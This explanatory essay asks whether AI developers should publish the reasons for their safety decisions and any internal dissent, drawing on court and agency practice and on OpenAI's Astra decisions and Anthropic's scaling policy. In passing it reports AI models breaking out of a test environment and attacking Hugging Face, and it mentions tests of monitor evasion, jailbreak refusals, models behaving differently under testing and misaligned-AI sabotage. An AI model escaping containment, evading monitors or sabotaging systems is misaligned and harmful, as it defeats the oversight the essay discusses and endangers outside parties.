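# Should AI developers publish the reasons for their safety decisions, and the disagreement behind them?

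## How AI developers make safety decisions, and what is being proposed

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers must repeatedly judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use in-house or sell. They deliberate in private, then announce their decisions with varying amounts of explanation. Judges, by contrast, explain their rulings in public, and in many countries a judge who disagrees with the majority publishes a dissent. Whether AI developers should do the same matters because the risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, fall largely on people outside the company.

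A safety decision is a decision, made in light of risk, to train, release, restrict, withhold or withdraw a model, to use it internally, or to change a rule that governs these choices. In August and September 2026, OpenAI made several such decisions about one model, Astra.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its model Astra. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI stopped all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls. The company had already slowed down after other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment some weeks earlier and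 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the Astra delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

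The decision to release followed on 1 September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI changed the model's rating from "cannot rule out" to a firm Critical, the first it had given, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The large training run had restarted four days before the decision.

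OpenAI also kept Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities from ordinary users. It planned to offer them first to a small group of testers, then give defenders wider access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not give a specific date for the general release.

OpenAI gave a good deal of reasoning in its three announcements, each bylined "OpenAI". The company did not say in any of them who had made the decision, what its internal advisers had recommended, or whether any adviser had objected.

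### The documents

Developers already publish several kinds of safety document. The most general is the safety framework, a developer's policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them. The Critical rating comes from OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each developer has its own approach, but the recurring parts include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight.

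A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The report gives the company's overall assessment of the risk and its reasons for proceeding.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from other safety-critical industries, and AI developers have not yet matched it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. But it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier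 model.

### Who decides

OpenAI's 2025 framework divides safety decisions between advisers, executives and the board. Staff test a model and write a report on its capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. If it has, the group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

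The recommendation and its rationale go to "OpenAI Leadership", the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership may accept or reject the advice. It can also decide without the group, a power OpenAI spelled out to make clear that the advisers cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process and can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision.

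Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, internal experts draft the risk report and the company asks staff to critique it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

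Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust normally only receive this material, but both must approve the report when "marginal risk" is a major part of the case for going ahead, that is, when Anthropic argues that its models add relatively little danger given the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

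Anthropic's exception for the argument from rivals, which requires more people to agree, makes sense because any developer can make that argument and a company under commercial pressure will find it attractive. OpenAI guards against the same temptation by setting conditions. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it stays more protective than the rival, and if it publicly acknowledges the change.

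The two companies also change their rules in different ways. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, a change goes from the advisory group to leadership, like any other decision, and the board can intervene.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company has since revised, corporate governance bodies review and approve the response when a model reaches an early-warning threshold for a dangerous capability. The company's examples included its own AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council, but it did not specify which body makes the final decision. Outsiders therefore have less information about who would be accountable for a release than they have for Anthropic or OpenAI.

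### What has changed at OpenAI since 2025

OpenAI has changed its decision structure less than the documents around it. In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The company still refers readers to the 2025 text for details of who decides on deployment.

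More has changed among the people who prepare the evidence. In July the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report. The remaining dispute, set out in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), is narrower than the headlines suggested. Senior staff now have separate responsibility for biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. The disagreement is over whether this arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team.

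The division of labour matters more to the decision process than the label does. The Safety Advisory Group depends on reports that others compile, and a group that receives its evidence separately for each subject probably has to put more of it together itself.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as a future step. The existing rule required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI halted the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. This may have followed the rule, if the new controls were the required standard and if a provisional rating triggered the rule at all. It may also have been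 a looser reading. A short statement of how OpenAI applied the rule would have settled the question, which the announcements leave open.

AI developers no longer make safety decisions only at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. Developers who gave reasons only at launch would leave out decisions made in the first two stages, including the August pause.

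### Three separate proposals

"Be more open about safety decisions" could mean at least three things, and a person can accept one without the others.

One proposal is for developers to publish a statement of why a safety decision was right, including the evidence against it and the rule they applied. Developers have partly adopted this. OpenAI committed in 2025 to releasing its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, and Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Under its newer framework, OpenAI also documents why it accepts the risk from a model and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, but documenting reasons is a weaker commitment than publishing them. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments, which need not include that whole document.

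Another proposal is to publish recorded dissents. A recorded dissent is a written disagreement from someone with a recognised part in a decision, kept with that decision. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to publishing these in its framework. Anthropic sends internal feedback to its board and the Trust along with the risk report, but its policy has no provision for releasing that feedback. The closest existing practice is external review, in which Anthropic asks outside reviewers to state publicly where they disagree with a report's key claims. Anthropic must commission such a review only if the report covers models able to automate AI research and is heavily redacted, or if the Trust requests one. A review requested by the Trust may stay private. Staff objections, if they become public at all, tend to do so through the press rather than an official route.

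The remaining proposal is attribution, or naming who held which view. A developer could instead publish a dissent unsigned, or give only the number of people who agreed with it. Names would let readers judge how much the dissenters knew about the matter. But naming employees would also expose them to their managers, future employers and strangers, and someone who strongly favours publishing dissent might well not support it.

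Each of these could also go to a narrower audience than the public. Anthropic gives the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted one to all staff with regular clearance. Developers give regulators the model reports they prepare under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while system cards are public. The audience could differ for each item, so someone could want a developer to publish its reasons, share dissents with a regulator and give names only to its board.

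An invented example helps show the differences. Suppose a developer's seven-member safety committee must advise on whether to release a new model. It recommends release by five votes to two. The majority points out that the tests found no sign of a dangerous capability, and the other two members reply that the tests were too short to rule one out. The chief executive follows the majority.

If the developer publishes only its reasons, readers learn that the tests found no problems, that the committee recommended release, and perhaps how long the tests ran. If the developer also publishes the disagreement, readers learn that two of the seven people closest to the evidence doubted the tests, and why, and an outside evaluator could run longer ones. If it also names the dissenters, readers might discover that the two had designed the tests, or that neither had any experience of testing, and would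 weigh the objection accordingly.

The vote is part of the invented example. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such a vote in its rules, and at OpenAI the chair could settle the split without anyone recording a count. The two members' objection is fairly realistic. OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold only because it could not rule out that they were, as it did with Astra on 7 August. At a company with that practice, the two members would be saying that the conditions for extra safeguards had already been met, and the five would have to answer that the tests, though short, had ruled the capability out.

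## Why courts and agencies give reasons, and whether the comparison fits a company

If the developer in that example publishes the majority's reason for releasing the model, that the tests found no sign of a dangerous capability, it also takes a position on models it has not built yet. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explains why in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), restating an argument he first made in "Giving Reasons" (1995). His argument accounts for much of what people want from judges' reasons, and for why judges sometimes prefer to give none.

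### A reason covers more than one decision

A reason is nearly always broader than the decision it explains, because to explain one case a person has to name something that other cases could share. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because a patient has high cholesterol has also given a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol, although something else about a patient may outweigh that reason.

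A reason applies to more cases than the one it was given for, so giving it creates a commitment. Someone who says he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa should expect a friend to ask for money for another charity that does the same. He may refuse, but he then has to point to a difference between the charities or say he has run out of money. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people rely on it and it is wrong to invite that reliance and then ignore it.

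Courts make such commitments on a large scale. When the US Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that segregated schools were inherently unequal, its reason applied to every segregated public school in the country, not just the ones in the case. A reason can also rest on a broader one. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Court struck down a state law against contraceptives because such laws restrict privacy. That reason relied on a right to privacy, which lawyers could then invoke in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

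Suppose the tests in the release example lasted three weeks. The majority's reason applies to any later model that passes the same tests. To hold such a model back, the developer has to name a difference, such as the new model being far more capable or behaving differently when it detects a test. The two dissenters are committed by their reason too. If three weeks was too short for this model, it was probably too short for the previous one, which they may have voted to release.

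If someone also asks the majority why a clean result is enough, they may answer that users will not find a capability that experts could not bring out in three weeks. This second reason is broader than the first, as privacy was broader than contraception. It would apply to flaws in the safeguards as well as to hidden abilities, and it looks weak once thousands of people have had the model for a year.

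A court's stated reasons do not settle later cases. Lawyers routinely argue that an earlier court's words went further than its case required and so do not bind anyone. But a lawyer who has to explain those words away is still at a disadvantage to one who can quote them. Courts also drop reasons that turn out to be too broad. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce agreements that kept homes from buyers of a particular race, reasoning that enforcement by a court turns private discrimination into an act of the state. Taken literally, that reasoning would also cover wills, contracts and trespass claims with a racial motive, and the Court would not go that far in later cases. Critics call a decision "unprincipled" when a court gives a reason that it will not follow in later cases.

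Schauer sees the commitment as a drawback as well as a benefit. A court that gives a reason commits itself in cases whose facts it cannot foresee, and the broader the reason, the more freedom it gives up. A judge may write a narrow opinion, or none, to avoid this. AI developers have more cause to worry than most courts do, since the models they judge change within months. They can limit the commitment by attaching conditions to a reason, such as the length of the tests, the tools the testers had and the model's general level of ability. Each condition makes the reason safer to give but less useful for predicting what the company will do next.

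A company can also publish evidence without committing itself to anything. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate does not bind OpenAI on its own, because a reader cannot tell whether 85% would have been enough for release. The rate becomes a reason in Schauer's sense only if OpenAI also states a rule, such as a minimum refusal rate.

### What judges' reasons are for

One purpose of requiring judges to give reasons is to constrain them, and this constraint starts before anyone reads the opinion. Judges sometimes abandon a result that seemed right in discussion because the opinion "won't write", meaning they cannot defend the result on paper. How often this happens and whether it improves decisions are questions for experiments. Reasons also help lower courts decide similar cases and help lawyers advise clients on whether a dispute is worth taking to court.

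Courts also give reasons so that higher courts can review their rulings, which is hard to do without knowing what a ruling rests on. Giving reasons also shows respect for the loser. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks (2020) quotes Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote in 1985, before she joined the Supreme Court, that a judgment without reasons looks arbitrary and that the losers above all want to know why they lost.

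Who needs to read the reasons depends on their purpose. Writing reasons can constrain a judge even if nobody else reads them. The appeal court and the losing party need to see the reasons, but both could receive them privately. Only guidance strictly requires publication, and it is the main purpose for a country's highest court. Fried, a former state supreme court judge, went so far as to write in *Scholars and Judges* (2000) that the US Supreme Court's "exercise of power is its reasons", because without them a ruling would matter to few people beyond the parties.

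Giving reasons may also substitute for the authority that comes from being elected. Deeks observes that institutions with weak electoral foundations, such as the federal courts, tend to have the strongest habits of explaining their decisions, while the elected Congress has no duty to give reasons for a statute. By that logic, the executives of an AI developer, whom no citizen elected, should explain thoroughly any decisions that put outsiders at risk.

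### Whether judges mean what they write

Reasons constrain and guide only if they relate to the decision. Hardly anyone thinks judges may lie in their opinions, but people disagree about what judges owe beyond not lying. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (Fallon, 2017) distinguishes a minimum duty from an ideal. Judges meet the duty if they use only arguments they believe valid, do not deliberately mislead, and try to show a reasonable reader how they could have found their reasons sufficient. The ideal is much more demanding and includes disclosing the moral and policy views that moved the judge and thoroughly examining the arguments on each side.

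Fallon applies the distinction to a judge who writes only that the plaintiff wins because a famous precedent "so dictates". Readers learn almost nothing about her reasoning, but if she believes what she wrote and is not trying to deceive anyone, she normally breaches no duty. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, also defends a duty that falls short of full candour. He was answering critics who feared that too much openness would damage the courts' legitimacy, sour relations among judges and scatter the law across separate opinions.

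A more basic objection comes from the Legal Realists, a group of American lawyers and scholars active in the early twentieth century. They thought that judges usually start with the result they want and then look for legal support. Schauer regards a version of this view as close to conventional wisdom, namely that opinions present decisions that involved real choice as if earlier cases had compelled them. *Understanding Constitutional Reasoning* distinguishes motivating reasons, which actually moved a person to act, from justifying reasons, which the person offers in defence. Officials, like everyone else, often keep their motives to themselves and offer whatever reasons they expect others to accept. According to *Legal reasoning* (2024), legal philosophers still disagree about whether the duty to give reasons controls judges' power or hides their discretion.

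The chief executive in the example might have sided with the majority mainly because a rival was about to launch, and not said so. The clean test results could still be a good reason for the decision, and an outside evaluator could check them without knowing about the rival. The motive matters more for what outsiders cannot check, such as whether the company stopped testing once it liked the results. If the chief executive sincerely thought the tests were sufficient, a statement that left out the rival would probably satisfy Fallon's minimum duty. That standard seems too low for a decision-maker who stands to profit, so there is a case for holding developers to one closer to the ideal than judges usually meet.

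### Where courts stay silent

Cohen (2009) observed in *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons* that, in current legal thinking, the rule of law has become inseparable from the idea that legal decision-makers justify their decisions. Courts nonetheless leave most of what they do unexplained. Trial judges rule on objections with a single word. American jurors give no reasons for a verdict, and the rules typically forbid them from doing so. Jurors may agree on a verdict for different reasons, and under the theory of the jury, as with the secret ballot, their thinking is shielded from outside examination. In Spain, by contrast, jurors must write down which evidence they relied on and why it convinced them.

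Even the US Supreme Court fully explains only a small share of its decisions. In the term that began in October 2006, it received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions after argument. It normally rejected the other petitions in one sentence. Schauer also reports that appeals to the federal courts of appeals rose by 110% between 1986 and 2008, while the number of judges rose by 15%. Those courts now decide many easy cases with no opinion, or with a short one that sets no precedent. Katz and Zamir (2025) likewise note in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* that many judicial decisions come with few reasons or none.

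Most of these unexplained decisions concern minor or straightforward matters, but emergency orders are an exception. The US Supreme Court can allow or block a policy while a lawsuit is under way, and it often does so in an unsigned order without explanation. Critics call this the "shadow docket" and argue that judges should justify their rulings in detail.

In the best-known defence of judges sometimes withholding reasons, *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons*, Cohen (2015) argued that giving reasons competes with guidance and sincerity as well as efficiency, all of which courts should care about. The conflict with sincerity might arise when a judge who needs three colleagues to sign an opinion has to put her name to an argument she finds weak.

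*Within the Sound of Silence* (2025) adds three situations in which a court may do better to say little. Having to put an impression of a witness's truthfulness into words may distort the judge's impression. In a hard case, a written reason may become a bad precedent, so it can be wise to settle the dispute without changing the doctrine. The paper's example is *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the ruling that ended the Florida recount. Silence can also leave room for public debate, as when the Supreme Court declined in 2014 to hear appeals over same-sex marriage.

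The defence from hard cases applies well to AI developers, because a loosely worded reason could cause trouble later in a case like the first model to receive a Critical rating. The efficiency argument applies too, since nobody would gain much from a public essay on every small change to a test. But the argument about debate does not fit. When the Supreme Court stayed silent in 2014, the public could still argue about the reasoned lower-court rulings that remained in force, whereas outsiders may not know that a silent developer has decided anything.

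Courts do not share a single standard for giving reasons. Cohen argued that common-law systems, such as England's, and civil-law systems, such as France's, handle this tension in increasingly similar ways. *The Reasons Highest Courts Give* (2026) complicates that claim. It compared the authorities that the top courts of England, France and Germany cited in contract cases, using 40 opinions from each country, from the 1880s and from 2007 to 2016. France stood apart, if any country did. England and Germany differed only in degree, and most German opinions from the 1880s already cited and distinguished earlier cases.

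In a separate study of a French court, Cohen concluded that giving reasons rarely guarantees any particular benefit, and that how much readers gain depends on how the judges understand the task. The same is likely to hold for companies, where staff who think of a safety statement as publicity will write it that way, whatever the template requires.

### What agencies have to explain

Agencies are government bodies that regulate areas such as medicines, securities and road safety. In the United States, a statute requires an agency that makes a rule to publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The courts have demanded much more, chiefly through two Supreme Court rulings.

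In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the securities regulator had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while it was considering the company's reorganisation. The regulator said that principles from earlier court rulings required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not, and it refused to uphold the order on any other ground, even one the regulator might have drawn from its own experience. A court therefore judges an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The agency may then decide again. In this case the regulator reached the same result for new reasons, which the Court accepted in 1947.

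*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983) was about what an agency's reasons must contain. The road-safety agency had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars because it expected most manufacturers to install belts that people could simply detach, and it no longer thought the rule would do much good. The Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal, in part because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. According to Deeks, the standard is that an agency must examine the relevant data, show a rational connection between the facts and its choice, and address the evidence against it. The case is directly relevant to AI developers' safety frameworks because the Court required as good an explanation for dropping a safety rule as for adopting one.

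Judges also occasionally check whether the stated reason is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that the explanation was contrived. Eidelson reads the Court's recent demands for reasoned explanation as supporting democratic checks on the executive. On this view, judges seldom second-guess the policy itself, but they make officials state their actual reasons so that voters can respond to those reasons.

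The European Union goes further in requiring reasons for legislation as well as administrative decisions. Perju's *Reason and Authority in the European Court of Justice* treats these two kinds of reason-giving separately. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires all legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based and to refer to any proposals, recommendations or opinions that the treaties required the institutions to obtain.

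A developer could adopt any of these rules for itself. Under a version of Article 296, OpenAI would have had to mention in its announcements about Astra that the Safety Advisory Group had given its advice, but would not have had to disclose the advice. Under a version of *Chenery*, the company could not defend its partial halt on 7 August with a reading of its framework that it worked out months later. It would have to stand by the explanation it gave in August or make the decision again. The *State Farm* standard would require the majority in the five-to-two example to answer the complaint that the tests were too short, because that complaint is evidence against their choice.

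### The comparison, feature by feature

Courts and agencies exercise public power under law. Companies ordinarily launch products without publishing their reasons, and an AI developer could reasonably ask why it should be different. The answer depends partly on the features of courts and agencies that give their reasons a purpose. An AI developer has most of these features only in part or not at all.

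| Feature | Court | US federal agency | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties with a right to an answer | The two sides | People who comment on a proposed rule | None outside; staff may comment in some companies |
| Precedent | Earlier rulings bind or carry weight | The agency must explain a change of course | The framework applies until the company changes it |
| Appeal | A higher court | The courts | The company's own board |
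| Independence | Judges usually keep their posts whatever they decide | Leaders often answer to an elected government | Executives choose the advisers, at least at OpenAI |
| No stake in the outcome | Judges with a financial interest step aside | The agency earns no profit from its rules | The company earns money from release |
| Duty to decide | Yes, once the court has taken a case | Often, under a statute | None |

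A judge who gives reasons is replying to the losing party's arguments, which shows that party respect. The people who would suffer most from an AI-assisted cyberattack have made no arguments to the developer, so respect for them can only mean, more loosely, that the company owes an explanation to people it exposes to risk. Advisers who lost a vote, or staff who criticised a draft risk report, are more like the losing party because they have made arguments and can expect an answer, but the company could answer them in an internal memo without publishing its reasons.

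The lack of precedent matters less than it might seem. Schauer's umbrella carrier has no legal obligation to be consistent, but he still owes his friends an explanation if he leaves the umbrella at home when rain is forecast. A developer's stated reasons create the same sort of expectation, although a company that ignores them risks only embarrassment. Guidance may even be worth more here than in law, because other developers, evaluators and governments face the same new problems and have few worked examples to learn from.

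Courts and agencies give reasons partly so that their decisions can be reviewed on appeal, and of their rationales, this one fits a company least well. The directors and trustees who oversee decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are part of the company's own structure and can read confidential documents, so their role is a good argument for putting reasons in writing but not for publishing them. Outsiders who read a published justification can usually do no more than criticise it.

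People sometimes give reasons even when no judge will review their decisions. Kochan (2026) describes the American Declaration of Independence as an exercise in reason-giving, meant to persuade readers at home and abroad. A company's safety announcement is similar in some ways. In both cases, the writers badly want support but don't have to satisfy a tribunal, so they have a motive to explain themselves and also to leave out whatever might weaken their case.

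Independence affects how far readers can rely on the reasons they are given. Fried points out that the Supreme Court deliberates in secret but decides on public materials. Anyone can read the parties' briefs and arguments and the record of the case. An outsider can therefore work through the same evidence and see whether the conclusion follows, even without knowing what the judges said to one another. Developers keep their deliberations and much of their evidence private, and the people who weigh that evidence depend on the company for their jobs. A developer that published its conclusions and reasoning, but gave no access to the underlying tests, would give its readers far less than a court does.

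The developer's financial stake makes its stated reasons less trustworthy, but it also strengthens the case for requiring them. "Giving Reasons", in a passage that Deeks quotes, suggests that a duty to give reasons may help where decisions are likely to come from "bias, self-interest, insufficient reflection, or simply excess haste". Those risks closely match the risks of a commercial race. According to the same passage, the duty will drive out illegitimate reasons when nothing else could plausibly explain the outcome. That will seldom be the case for AI developers, since a company can nearly always find a respectable reason for a release.

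The difference in the last row of the table changes what a good reason has to contain. A court that has taken a case must find for one side even if the arguments are almost equal, so a slight advantage is enough to justify the result. A developer can usually wait, so to justify a release it has to explain why acting now is better than testing for another month. A clean result on the existing tests does not explain that. In the five-to-two example, this is the dissenters' whole objection. The majority would have to answer it, and they might have a good answer, for instance that defenders need the model before attackers obtain something similar.

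### Whether an agency is the closer model

A developer is more like an agency than a court, mainly because developers and agencies face similar questions. Courts give mostly legal reasons. Agencies, as Deeks describes them, also give social, economic and policy reasons, and they are supposed to use their own expertise to weigh the evidence. An agency deciding whether a seatbelt rule will save lives has to forecast from incomplete data, as does a developer deciding whether a model's safeguards will hold. US agencies also have to explain to a White House office why a proposed rule is better than the alternatives. For a developer, the alternatives would include a delay, a smaller release or stronger safeguards.

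The comparison between agencies and companies has limits. Stack's *An Administrative Jurisprudence* lists five things that the rule of law requires of agencies: authorisation, notice, justification, coherence and procedural fairness. A company could supply the last four itself by announcing its rules in advance, explaining its decisions, keeping them consistent and hearing objections fairly. Authorisation has to come from someone else. Congress gives an agency the power to decide how much risk the public should bear from cars, but no legislature has given an AI developer the equivalent power over its models. In most regulated industries, the company applies and the agency judges the application. A developer that decides under its own framework does both jobs, and would still do both if it published its reasons.

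National security decisions, which courts rarely review, are a still closer match to a company's decisions. Deeks studied those that US officials make and justify entirely within the executive branch, often in classified documents. As in a company, colleagues and superiors read the reasons, and no outside body reviews them. She argues that written reasons still improve decisions, help the people carrying them out understand the aim, and hold officials to some consistency. But she is comparing them with giving no reasons at all, and she holds that public reasons are almost always preferable in a democracy.

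If she is right, a developer could get much of the benefit of constraint, and all of the benefit of internal review, from careful documents that it keeps private. The case for publishing them then has to rest mostly on guidance for others who face the same decisions, on what the company owes to the people it puts at risk, and on whether outside criticism can serve any of the functions that an appeal serves for a court.

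## What a published justification for an AI safety decision contains

Outsiders can learn from a developer's safety decision or usefully criticise it only if they can read the reasons for it. Much of what developers publish about safety describes tests. Other statements look like reasons but only describe what caused a decision or give an argument that someone thought of afterwards.

### Tests, causes and reasons

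A description of tests tells readers what the developer measured. Most of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model released on 3 September 2026, describes tests. These concern jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules), hallucinations, and the model's ability to evade monitors, and they include tests by outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. A reader could accept every figure and still think that OpenAI should have waited to release the model. The much shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, connects a finding to an action. It says that OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity because Astra had reached the Critical level.

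An explanation gives the cause of a decision, whether or not the decision was right. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A New York Times story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), suggests another cause of the company's weak security. It reports that two employees raised the alarm months earlier, and that executives told them testing had to move quickly to meet release dates. Both accounts may be true, but neither is a reason to think OpenAI decided well.

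A justification argues that the decision was right. OpenAI nearly gave one for the same gap in its monitoring. In *Pacing model development*, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs. It considered these the riskiest work because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools and networks. A reader can challenge that reasoning, for instance by asking why a capable model in a cybersecurity test did not count as equally risky.

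A rationalisation is a justification that someone makes up afterwards and presents as the original reason. If OpenAI ranked its work by risk before the breach, the ranking was its reason for leaving some models unmonitored, but a ranking drawn up after the breach would be a rationalisation. An outsider would need a document from before the breach to tell the difference. A rationalisation may contain a good argument, but it isn't evidence that anyone weighed the risk in time.

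OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019, at first withholding the largest version for fear of misuse. In a 2025 post, quoted in Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*, the company gave GPT-2 as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It linked that caution to an older belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap, and said it now favoured releasing systems and learning from how people use them. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said the GPT-2 release had itself been gradual, with OpenAI sharing what it learned at each step. If he is right, OpenAI recast a sensible decision as an overreaction, which made its current policy look like progress. Readers can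 judge the dispute because OpenAI published its reasons in 2019.

### What Anthropic requires of its risk reports

In section 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets out what each risk report has to contain. The first items are factual. Anthropic must say how it chose its threat models, which are specific ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe. It has to cover at least four:

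- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare expertise that new weapons of this kind require
- sabotage by a misaligned AI system that people rely on and that has access to sensitive assets
- automating research, especially AI research, fast enough to threaten international security

The list does not include cyberattacks by users, the danger that led to OpenAI's decisions about Astra. Anthropic can add them, and readers should be able to tell from its stated criteria why it did or did not.

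For each model the report covers, Anthropic must describe the evidence about what the model can do and how it tends to behave, as well as the safeguards and how well they work. The company also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. This matters because a developer that looks only for evidence that its model is safe will probably find some.

Anthropic must next assess the risk that remains after the safeguards, both for each threat model and overall, and say whether it thinks it has crossed the thresholds at which it recommends stronger protections for the whole industry. It then has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The policy contains no rule for making that comparison. For example, it doesn't set how much benefit would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic could therefore give a different kind of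 answer in each report without breaking its policy.

Anthropic must also report where its safeguards departed from what it described last time and which of its published safety goals it missed. If it began using a model internally between reports, and that model falls within the new report's scope, it must describe how it made that decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable. This review covers choices that a document written for a product launch would miss. But Anthropic may write it months after the decisions, when it is easy to rationalise them, so its reliability depends on the notes people made at the time.

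If Anthropic publicly releases a model between risk reports, and that model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks. The policy does not require this analysis to explain why the benefits justify the risks. That explanation can wait for the next risk report, which may be up to six months away.

Anthropic must publish more if it judges the risk from the whole industry's systems to be high and defends going ahead partly on the ground that its own models add relatively little to that risk. It must then compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also say what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This last duty is a good one, because a company that says others would build the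 same thing anyway should have to show that it tried to get rules that would bind them too. The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high, and none of these duties apply if it judges the risk to be moderate.

### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is about deployment in a given context, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case for giving Astra to a few vetted testers would therefore not cover giving it to everyone. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which should not go ahead if it cannot make the argument.

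The essay *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that a company publish a report gathering all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk there, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and dangers that the evidence cannot rule out. The report would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

The author worries most about how writing a safety case affects the researchers who write it. Their task is to argue that a model is safe, and they will probably know that the company would go ahead even if they failed. The author also doubts that companies will make serious safety cases for the gravest risks. Informed people disagree a great deal about those risks, so readers may learn more from the evidence than from one company's verdict. The author thinks that checking whether companies follow their own safety policies would not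 be enough, because those policies are extremely weak and vague.

The essay also presents an objection to this view. Evidence about powerful new models will be sparse, and companies can choose not to look for more. This lack of evidence counts against release if the public asks whether a company has shown its model to be safe, but in favour of release if the public asks whether anyone has shown it to be dangerous. Outsiders who no longer demand a safety case might therefore lose their best argument for stopping.

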